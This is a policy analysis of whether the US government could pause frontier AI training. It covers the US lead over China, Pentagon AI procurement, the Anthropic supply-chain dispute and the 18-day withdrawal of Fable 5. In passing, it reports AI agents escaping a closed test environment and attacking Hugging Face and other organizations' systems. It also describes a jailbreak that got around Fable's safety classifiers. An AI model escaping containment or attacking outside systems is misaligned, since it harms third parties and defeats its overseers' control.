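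The economist Tyler Cowen thinks the United States would lose its lead if bureaucratic procurement replaced the private AI companies, because it would destroy the firms that are making the progress. TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026) summarizes his argument. He argues that the Manhattan Project succeeded under top-down control, but that private companies built the strongest AI models, even in China, where the state is far more powerful. He thinks the difficulty is people, since the best researchers earn tens of millions of dollars and governments have a poor record of building advanced software on a large scale.

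Adam Thierer makes a more general version of this argument in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that nobody knows in advance which technical ideas will work, so competing companies try many of them and the market shows which are good. Under state control, officials would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He thinks partial measures such as government shareholdings would have the same problem.

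Cowen's point about staff is the stronger of the two, partly because a project run by the defence department would lose people for reasons other than pay. People of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025, according to Qian. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. A project that required American citizenship and a security clearance would have to turn many such researchers away, and some might go to Chinese companies.

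It is harder to judge how much a single project would lose by trying fewer ideas. The loss would be small if progress comes mostly from running known methods on more chips, but it could be large if progress depends on discoveries like the reasoning models of 2024, which changed how every company trained its systems. A merged project could keep several competing teams, as Hadshar and Davidson pointed out, but its directors would still decide how to divide the chips between them.

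Aschenbrenner's version of a project avoids some of these problems, because the companies would work under contract and keep many of their own staff. But even a well-run merger would take time, as people moved to secure sites and waited for clearances. This delay would not be a useful pause, and if it lasted four months while China kept going, the lead would shrink from 6.5 months to 2.5, and the longest possible pause from 5.5 months to 1.5.

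#### Theft

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pooled project could pause for 7.5 months, that separate companies under a regulator could pause for 5.5 months, and that a theft of the newest weights would make any pause impossible. If spies had a 20% chance of stealing the weights from the separate companies, the expected pause available to those companies would be 4.4 months. The pooled project would have a longer expected pause as long as its own chance of losing the weights stayed below about 41%.

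The project could therefore accept being a more tempting target, within limits. Stolen weights might also do slightly less damage than this assumes, because a country needs many chips to run a model at scale. In *Why America Wins*, a commentary on its *AI 2027* scenario, the AI Futures Project expects China to steal both algorithmic secrets and finished weights but remain three to six months behind through 2028 because it has far less computing power.

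#### Lengthening the lead without taking over the companies

In November 2026 the US government tried to lengthen the lead without running any AI company. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, rented chips provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. ChinaTalk estimates that each additional 10 percentage points of this rented power that the rule stops will delay the growth of China's computing power by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The delay in capability would probably be shorter.

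Moonshot would suffer most. It expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times. That would roughly halve its speed, although this estimate reflects the loss of chips rather than the loss of a leader to follow. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, distinguishes the two effects in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), published by VOA, the US government's broadcaster, which uses "SI" for AI in general. He expects the defences against distillation to slow updates to existing models soon, and the loss of rented chips to slow the large training runs behind the next generation.

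The rule also suggests which parts of government want a longer lead. ChinaTalk reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it after the Commerce Department had long delayed it. Security officials were therefore more willing than trade officials to restrict a profitable business. But Commerce has to enforce the rule, and ChinaTalk doubts it will. A week after the rule appeared, Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to bring back its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had stepped down during a scandal over chip diversion.

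The controls may also shorten the lead later. Experts told AFP that the controls would give Beijing another reason to speed up work on its own advanced chips (*US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, The Korea Times, 2026). The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. If it can, American officials who waited for a longer lead before pausing could have missed their best chance to do so.

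### How Beijing would respond

A rival's response matters most if it changes how fast the rival advances. If the United States started a national project, how much Beijing could speed up its companies would depend on what it is already doing.

Most of the evidence from 2026 supports the doubts that Lovely and others raised about whether the Chinese government is racing to AGI. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes Chinese national programs that aim to put AI into manufacturing, health care, education and government services. In written testimony to Congress in April 2026, Chan wrote that Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese AI developers, planned to spend more than $53 billion on AI over three years, while the four biggest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

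Even the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which called for a race to AGI in 2024, now describes a Chinese strategy that doesn't depend on a single breakthrough model. Its *Two Loops* (March 2026) explains how China benefits from releasing its models openly and cheaply, which leads people to adopt them widely and Chinese companies to improve them faster.

Beijing's treatment of Nvidia's H200 chip is better evidence of its priorities than any of its plans. After the United States approved sales of the chip in January 2026, the Chinese government told its AI companies to hold off, to protect its own chip industry. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* (2026) says that Beijing has in effect blocked imports. A government that believed AGI was close and would decide the balance of power would probably have taken every chip it could get.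 Beijing seems to have accepted slower models now in exchange for independence from American suppliers later. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes such a plan, in which China spends about ten years catching up on chips and accepts weaker models in the meantime.

But Chinese companies could catch up during an American pause without their government's help. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu are unprofitable and have to keep releasing better models to raise money, according to Mint. Tang Jie of Zhipu told Elon Musk in June that China would match what was then Anthropic's best model before early 2027. The basic case, with r = 1, requires only that these companies carry on as they are.

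#### Steering companies without owning them

The H200 decision also shows that Beijing can direct its companies. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) describes this as steering. The state reviews companies' security, requires them to register their models, rents them computing power, and draws them into projects with state-owned firms. With so many ways to influence a company, it has little need to seize one. A nationalized laboratory might also lose its best researchers and fall behind, even with privileged access to the state's chips. The article found no evidence that Chinese AI companies were deeply involved in the country's military industry, while American intelligence agencies already use American models.

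An American national project could affect whether Beijing takes firmer control of Chinese AI companies. The Cairo Review lists several things that might lead Beijing to do so, including evidence that American companies had crossed a dangerous capability threshold while China still depended on private firms. Beijing would probably begin with stricter licensing, compulsory government access to models and control over who gets computing power. Chinese analysts already see the Anthropic engineers working inside the NSA as proof that Washington will let national security override a company's safety commitments. They would probably see a merger of the American companies under the defence department as a much stronger sign of this.

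If Beijing responded by giving most of China's chips to one company, as it does in *AI 2027*, that company could speed up considerably. By the rough relation above, quadrupling a company's computing power would gain it about 6.5 months, as much as the whole American lead, while merging three American companies would gain about five months. After great effort by both governments, the American lead could be no longer than before. The American project would then face a more hostile rival, and its officials would probably want a larger lead.

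Cowen's argument also applies to China. If state control drives away good researchers and slows the work, a Chinese national project would also be slow, and an American project that provoked one might do less damage than its critics expect. It would be inconsistent to argue that nationalization would ruin American AI but make Chinese AI unbeatable. Beijing has more experience directing private companies than Washington does, so it might manage a national project less clumsily. But Chinese policy documents emphasize attracting talent and supporting private firms, which suggests that officials there also worry about the harm too much control could do.

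Beijing's power over its companies could also help a pause. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considers whether Chinese regulators will license, lock down or leave alone a Chinese model with hacking abilities like those of Mythos, a decision they will soon face. The Chinese government can keep its companies from buying chips they want, so it could probably also order them to stop a training run. If it did so as part of an agreement with Washington, r would be zero, and the length of the American lead would no longer limit the pause.

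## How the Pentagon has dealt with AI companies

No American security agency has yet had to decide whether to halt a frontier training run, because private companies still do the training. But the Pentagon has become a customer of those companies, and the behavior it rewards and punishes in them gives some idea of how its officials would weigh speed against caution if they had more control. So far, Pentagon officials have asked for new models sooner and with fewer conditions, and have cut off the one company that refused to drop its conditions.

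### From partnerships to direct contracts

The AI companies entered classified and weapons work by partnering with existing military contractors. In November 2024 Anthropic announced a partnership with Palantir and Amazon's cloud business that gave defence and intelligence agencies access to its Claude models for work up to the "secret" level. In December OpenAI announced it would work with Anduril, a maker of drones and autonomous weapons, on systems that defend against enemy drones.

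The Pentagon then signed directly with AI companies, giving OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in June and July 2025. Anthropic signed its contract in July, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial models to its staff, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The Pentagon wants all three million of its military and civilian personnel to use the site.

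The military has been slower to use these models than many ordinary customers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who pays for Claude at home and can use it to do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official said staff could not build AI agents on GenAI.mil or connect its models to their email. The military is too far behind to be impatient for the next model yet, despite what its leaders write about speed.

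### "Speed wins"

Hegseth set out what he wanted in a six-page strategy dated 9 January from the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (2026). He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, say how imperfect it could be before its risks outweighed those of moving slowly, or give evidence for the comparison.

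Several orders put this into practice:

- The Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs the Pentagon's AI programs, had to arrange for the newest models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth made this a "primary procurement criterion" for buying models.
- A new "Barrier Removal Board" would meet every month and could waive any requirement that was not set by law.
- Seven "pace-setting projects", including one to develop AI agents for battle management, had to give a first demonstration within six months and report progress monthly.
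- Within 180 days, every contract for AI services had to allow "any lawful use" of the models.

Hegseth also told the office to measure how quickly projects deployed AI, how much people used it, how it affected missions, and how objective the models were. None of these measures counts accidents or failures. A project leader who spent an extra month testing a system would score worse on speed and no better on the other measures unless the testing improved the results.

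A company could stop training for six months without missing a deadline under the 30-day rule, because the 30 days begin when it releases a model. But the rule leaves less time to find a model's faults before soldiers depend on it. Outside users often discover faults in the first weeks after release, when the military would already be installing the model.

Hegseth wrote that competition between small teams drove American leadership in commercial AI, and he wanted the same kind of competition inside the Pentagon. He did not propose merging the companies. His position is closer to Thierer's view that progress comes from many competing attempts than to Aschenbrenner's plan to pool everyone's chips. A defence secretary with these views would be unlikely to ask for a single AGI project, although he might still want the companies to move faster.

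The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that a later strategy, for using language models and AI agents on warships and with Marine Corps units, repeats the trade-off between speed and alignment. These systems have to work even when an enemy has cut their communications, so nobody ashore could correct them during that time. In autumn 2026 the department was also advertising a Super Intelligence Office to put such tools into soldiers' hands "at speed and scale", according to Soldier Systems Daily (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general.

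### The June memorandum

Trump's instructions to the security agencies five months later were more balanced. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he told them to get the most advanced models to their staff "without delay" but set no specific deadline. He gave the defence secretary and intelligence chiefs 120 days to change their purchasing rules so they could quickly bring in new models from several companies.

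He also required every AI system the agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". He defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary, which is close to what safety researchers want. The agencies had to write standard methods for testing AI, plan a test range, and fund research into making systems easier to control.

Experts disagree about how much restraint the June memorandum adds. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum and the executive order three days before it as a turn towards a more cautious, "custodial" policy. Two former officials give separate assessments in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. Horowitz, who worked on military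 AI policy at the Pentagon, finds more continuity with Biden's policy than change, but doubts that everyone will trust this White House to carry it out. The privacy group EPIC is more critical, saying in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Trump pays only "lip service" to civil liberties.

Klare has a point, because the agencies now have duties that Hegseth's strategy did not give them. If they applied the controllability standard strictly, they could refuse a model that behaved unpredictably, which would give companies a commercial reason to make their models easier to control. But the standard covers only systems the agencies use, so a company could train a far more dangerous model without breaking any rule in the memorandum, as long as it did not sell that model to the government.

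Trump's memorandum requires the agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or substantially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This could make it harder for a company to respond to danger. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

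The military has good reason for this rule, since a commander can't plan an operation around software that its maker might switch off halfway through. But if a company discovered that a model it had already supplied was deceiving its users, it would need the government's approval to withdraw that model from military use, though it could stop training the next one without asking anyone. If officials thought the fault less serious than the company did, the model would stay in service.

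The government itself kept the power to switch models off. A week after Trump signed the memorandum, the Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to disable its two newest models for all customers. The administration evidently does not object to someone being able to withdraw a model suddenly, only to a company having that power over the military.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Trump's rule about disabling models followed a long dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over who decides how the military may use AI. The Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic accepted most military work but would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

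In February 2026, Amodei defended the limit on fully autonomous weapons by arguing that current models were too unreliable to run them and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He objected to surveillance because AI can assemble scattered information, each piece harmless and often legal to buy, into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Existing law did not prevent this, so a promise to act lawfully would not have satisfied him.

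Pentagon officials replied that they had no interest in either use. They objected to letting a supplier decide which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. If a model refused an instruction during a fight, or its maker claimed that an operation broke its terms, people could die. The officials answer to the president and Congress, and Amodei to his company's board and investors.

In late February, Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to accept all lawful uses of Claude. He said that if it refused, he would either use the Defense Production Act to compel it, though it was doubtful that the act allowed this, or declare the company a supply-chain risk. Amodei pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, because one implied that the military could not do without Claude and the other that Claude was too dangerous to use.

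Anthropic refused, and Hegseth chose the second option. He announced the designation on 27 February and signed the formal determination on 3 March, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The designation barred Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's supply chain, including contractors' work for the department.

Hegseth based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge its use of each in a different court. In August a federal court in California ruled for the company on the first law. It found that the designation did not meet the law's requirements and was an unconstitutional attempt to punish Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

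On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld, two to one, the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains the reasoning. The majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and because national security was involved, they resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour. They thought the government had shown a real risk, because Claude had declined to help researchers at one agency and Anthropic had objected that an operation the Pentagon was considering would break its terms.

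The two rulings conflict less than they seem to because they concern different laws. The first law applies only to a supplier with a bad motive, and the California court found that Anthropic had none. The appeals judges did not dispute this, but the majority read the second law as also covering a supplier that might cause harm without meaning to. The dissenting judge thought the second law required malicious intent too.

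Some of the government's evidence was weak. The government gave up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery, and Anthropic had already resolved the refusals that the court cited. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates to it. By that reasoning, the maker of almost any AI system that receives updates could count as a supply-chain risk, and a court would have to trust officials to use the power sparingly.

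Seventeen former senior officials, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and the former national security advisers Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, asked the court to reconsider. In their filing of 20 October they argued that Hegseth had announced his decision first and found reasons later. They warned that a company can't keep its promises to make AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". They also argued that the ruling could deprive the government of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, which the Pentagon still wanted.

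On 18 November the administration urged the full D.C. Circuit to deny Anthropic a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Anthropic had asked for one five days earlier (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

By then the Pentagon had replaced most of what Anthropic supplied. On 10 September Michael, the undersecretary in charge of research and engineering, told reporters that the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models and expected to finish by the end of the month. Months earlier, it had moved the work on Maven, a Palantir system that analyses images and video to find possible targets. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok much faster. Michael was not neutral, but he had shown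 that the Pentagon could replace a leading supplier in about half a year.

Michael also said that, regardless of the dispute, the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model for this work. He wanted several suppliers because the leading company changes "every month" or even every week. Under this policy, a company that paused alone would gradually lose work as its models fell behind. The policy therefore weakens voluntary pauses by single companies much more than industry-wide pauses, in which no company would lose its place.

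### How the Pentagon checks its own projects

The dispute was partly about whether the government could be trusted to set its own limits. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how the Pentagon applies its rules for "responsible AI". The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and six "tenets" for applying them in 2021, and in 2022 it listed 64 tasks for carrying out the tenets.

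In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, the auditors reported that the department had 378 uses of AI in February. For a closer look they surveyed ten parts of the department about one project each. The projects included tools that identify targets automatically, process surveillance and help with tactical decisions. NPR's account of the survey, in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, gives these answers from the ten officials:

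- Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the responsible AI tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.
- Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets.

The first answer may not be bad news, since a good review should find risks. The other four projects may be safer, or their teams may have looked less carefully. The third answer is more worrying, because people can't correct a weapon's mistakes if they don't notice them. However, some projects were at an early stage, and their teams may not have decided yet. Ten selected projects out of 378 are too few to show how common these problems are, and the officials were reporting on their own work.

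The evidence about staff and organization is stronger because it covers the whole department. By April 2026 the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks from 2022, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Only three of the ten posts in the Responsible AI Division were filled in February. A council that brings together the people applying the rules did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials in four parts of the department said working together could have eased problems they had during that gap.

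The GAO recommended a written charter for the council and action on the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, but its officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the empty posts during a reorganization.

That reorganization also changed who supervises the Chief Digital and AI Office, which contains the division. The office used to report directly to the deputy defence secretary, but since August 2025 it has reported to the undersecretary for research and engineering, now Michael. Hegseth's strategy put the same undersecretary in charge of the Barrier Removal Board, so the official responsible for removing delays also oversees the people most likely to ask for them.

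Even those people are not responsible for asking for delay. Officials told the GAO that the division's task was to speed up AI adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring. The auditors similarly argued that soldiers will adopt AI sooner if they have reason to trust it. This argument is a sensible way to persuade an organization that cares about speed, but it gives nobody a reason to recommend stopping when caution and speed conflict.

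### From buying models to building them

Hegseth was writing about putting finished, commercial models into use when he judged moving too slowly to be a greater danger than imperfect alignment. When a chatbot that drafts reports misreads an instruction, the harm is usually small, and someone who expects disaster from superintelligence could still agree that the Pentagon should adopt such tools faster. His sentence therefore doesn't settle whether the Pentagon would keep a national project running after an alarming test result.

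The strategy applies the same rule not only to chatbots but also to AI agents for planning campaigns and carrying out attacks, where an error could kill people. Hegseth told officials to approach risk "as if we were at war" and made no exception for more capable models. Given the earlier estimates of the American lead, security officials would need to be about 18% as willing to pause as company managers to produce the same expected pause. Hegseth's strategy is a reason to lower our estimate of officials' willingness, but we can't tell from it whether the true figure is above or below 18%.

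His Barrier Removal Board could undermine the safety board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposed for a national project, whose approval the project would need before each major step. If the defence department ran the project under this strategy and the safety board's powers came only from department policy, the Barrier Removal Board could waive them at its next monthly meeting. To prevent that, Congress would have to write the safety board's powers into law, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposed.

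Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also suggests how a classified national project could limit dissent. Anthropic could refuse, explain its reasons publicly and sue, and it won one of its two cases. If its researchers had worked in such a project, they could have objected only through the project's own procedures, or resigned, whether or not the Pentagon was right.

### Whether defence money sets the pace

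Officials could also affect the pace of AI through what they pay for, but the sums are small. If Anthropic had received the whole $200 million from its contract over two years, the $100 million a year would have been about 0.7% of its revenue, which the company said in February 2026 was running at about $14 billion a year. A company of that size whose revenue doubles every year would replace the lost contract with about four days of growth.

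The Pentagon's spending is even smaller next to the industry's. The four contracts of 2025 were worth at most $800 million together, about an eight-hundredth of the $650 billion that the biggest cloud and internet companies planned to spend in 2026. Later agreements for classified work and GenAI.mil will have added to the Pentagon's share, but they would have to be enormous to change the comparison much. Hegseth wrote that the "accelerating pace" of the race came from the private sector, and that the Pentagon would make use of the hundreds of billions of dollars companies were already investing.

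For now, ordinary customers and investors have much more influence than the Pentagon over how fast companies train new models. The Pentagon's demand for new models within 30 days adds little pressure on a company that already wants to release them as soon as it can. If company managers decided to pause, they probably wouldn't change their minds for fear of losing defence contracts.

The supply-chain designation could cost a company more than its own contract, because it also affects contractors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defence contractors provide 10% of a company's revenue and half of them stop using its models altogether because that is simpler than keeping Pentagon work separate. The company would lose 5% of its revenue and, at the same rate of growth, recover it in about four weeks. That is still not much money, but other companies' managers could reasonably worry about becoming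 the next target, especially if they hoped for government help with power supplies, permits or chips.

Anthropic's behaviour gives a rough idea of how strong these pressures are. It gave up the contract rather than drop its two limits, and the loss did not slow its release of new models, including Claude Opus 5.5. But a company that limits how its models are used loses little beyond the customers who object, while one that paused training would risk its position with all of its customers.

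The Pentagon would have more power over AI companies if Congress funded AGI as it funded the atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner expects a national project to need trillions of dollars. If most of that money came from the defence budget, the Pentagon would no longer be a minor customer that takes whatever models the companies decide to build. Its officials would decide how much computing power to buy and when to start the next training run, and they could go from requiring delivery within 30 days to requiring continuous training.

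## How Washington responded to the 2026 calls for a slowdown

Pentagon officials have mostly dealt with finished models. In the summer and autumn of 2026, the companies that build these models began asking for slower development, so the government had to respond to the idea of a pause. This has been the closest thing so far to a direct test of what the government would do.

### What the companies did and asked for

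OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026, after AI agents they had built broke into outside organizations' systems. OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Each company's managers ordered its pause, and there is no sign that any government official tried to prevent either one.

Staff asked for slower progress in a July letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei made a similar appeal in his September essay. Martin, a former Treasury official who worked on reviews of foreign investment, writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within a day. Martin thinks none of them wanted to slow down without some assurance that the others would not take advantage.

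Investors gave OpenAI and Anthropic another reason to keep going. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above $1 trillion, and AI stocks fell after the calls for a slowdown, although Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale. Martin cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of American economic output in 2027, so a slowdown might hurt the whole economy. This gave the government a reason to dislike a slowdown that was unrelated to China.

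### The June testing order

Trump signed his order on voluntary testing three months before Amodei's essay. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the order with a rejected draft from May. The draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before its developer shared it with other partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30.

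In the spring, part of the industry was lobbying for a shorter delay. BGR does not identify the officials involved, and they may not have worked for the companies that later wanted to slow down. But a government that wants to hold models back for longer can expect companies to resist a specific rule.

Trump opened the order, as printed in the Federal Register, by crediting American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Most of the rest is about protecting computers from AI-assisted attacks. Agencies had 30 days to strengthen the defences of military and civilian networks, and the Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would find and fix software flaws together. The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the testing arrangement.

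The early access makes sense as part of this work because officials and a few trusted companies can use a powerful hacking model first and repair some of the flaws it finds before criminals exploit them. The order therefore gives defenders more time, but only against dangers that a software repair can fix.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, before the testing arrangement existed. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners.

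Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told officials Fable's release date several times and that they did not object. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable's safeguards, and none of them had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour.

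The withdrawal happened very quickly:

- **11 June.** Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about another subject, and they encouraged him to tell Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted the administration that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.
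- **12 June, 1 p.m.** Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models. A source at the company says they did not explain the threat.
- **12 June, 5:21 p.m.** Anthropic received a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign national could use either model.
- **12 June, about 10 p.m.** Anthropic had shut off both models for everyone, because it could not check its users' nationalities.
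- **26 June.** The Commerce Department let selected organizations and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 again.
- **30 June.** The department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

#### Why the government acted

Anthropic says Lutnick's letter did not give details of the danger. But the company and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, agree that the jailbreak was the immediate cause of the export controls, though they disagree about what happened after it. Sacks says Amodei refused to act and the administration imposed the controls reluctantly, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a source close to Anthropic who says the company never refused to fix anything.

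The jailbreak looks too minor to explain such a drastic step. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the Amazon researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Every other model that Anthropic tested, including weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could check it. Anthropic shared the Amazon report with Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Administration officials maintained that the jailbreak gave access to the model's full hacking abilities.

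Reports from unnamed sources suggest that officials were already worried. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organizations that would get access to an earlier version of Mythos, and the administration approved the list. The company then told officials that it had added about 50 more. According to a Washington Post report recounted by Herrera and Nolan, one was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic says the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Other reports identified the firm as SK Telecom, which denied any link to China.

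The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable. If so, a security agency did ask for this restriction, and the jailbreak gave the administration an occasion to grant that earlier request.

Senator Mark Warner has offered a possible motive. He said the NSA's director told a classified briefing on 11 June that Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems, "not in weeks, but in hours". This would explain the NSA's urgency better than a jailbreak that weaker models could match, but no agency has confirmed it, as TechSpot's *Anthropic Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems* points out. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* gives a different explanation, that officials feared China could use Mythos or copy it through distillation. Both fears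 could have played a part.

#### What kind of restraint it was

The episode is evidence against the idea that security officials always prefer speed. They supported taking the best product of Anthropic, a leading American company, off the market on disputed evidence while the company was preparing to sell shares. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, publicly backed the decision the next day, writing that some things were "simply more important than revenue cycles".

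Keeping a model out of China's reach preserves or lengthens the US lead, while pausing training uses it up. Someone who cares only about staying ahead could therefore favour the restriction and oppose the pause, as Bessent did. According to Fortune, he told Amodei in June that he was making a bad decision. In September, Bessent said that the United States could not pause because China would not.

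The wish to protect government networks is closer to Amodei's reasons for slowing down. An administration official told Axios that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration, so it could check that the government's security systems were ready. This would hold back a model's release until defences were ready, but the company's researchers could still use it to build the next one while the government repaired its networks.

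During the 18 days, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, and CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards. This safety work was useful, but it dealt with only one technique and made the model reject more harmless programming requests. It did not address the possibility that the model would pursue goals of its own, which is the main reason researchers want a long pause.

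Officials also had trouble deciding when the restriction should end. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts think that is impossible with current methods, so the condition would have kept Fable off the market indefinitely. The government eventually accepted weaker safeguards. Anthropic has since proposed that companies and officials score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. Officials who ordered a training pause would need a similar standard for ending it, and a fault in a model's goals would be harder to score than a jailbreak.

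#### What the government got in return

Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research.

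The June order barred the use of its testing provisions to create a compulsory licence, but ten days later the Commerce Department required a licence under a different law. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime", because companies would not want to antagonise the White House. Other companies had a strong reason to volunteer for testing.

This power may not survive a court challenge. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that Lutnick's letter was "on very shaky legal ground", since Congress did not design export controls for online services. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog similarly argues that, under a 2016 rule, the Commerce Department treated technology as released only when someone gained real knowledge of it, and a customer who types questions into Fable never sees its weights. The government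 lifted the order after 18 days, so it never had to defend the order fully.

### Secret measures and a public accord

The administration kept working privately with the companies during the summer. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in early August that lawmakers were criticizing an "ad-hoc" strategy and that the safety measures were secret. Officials also kept their testing framework secret. Meanwhile, technology companies were suggesting ideas that would let them keep receiving federal contracts.

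Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because a hostile state could learn from them which abilities the NSA fears most, but it makes less sense to hide the rules about what happens when a model fails. Companies said that to slow down, they needed a delay to apply to everyone, and they can't be confident it will if they don't know whether their rivals face the same consequences.

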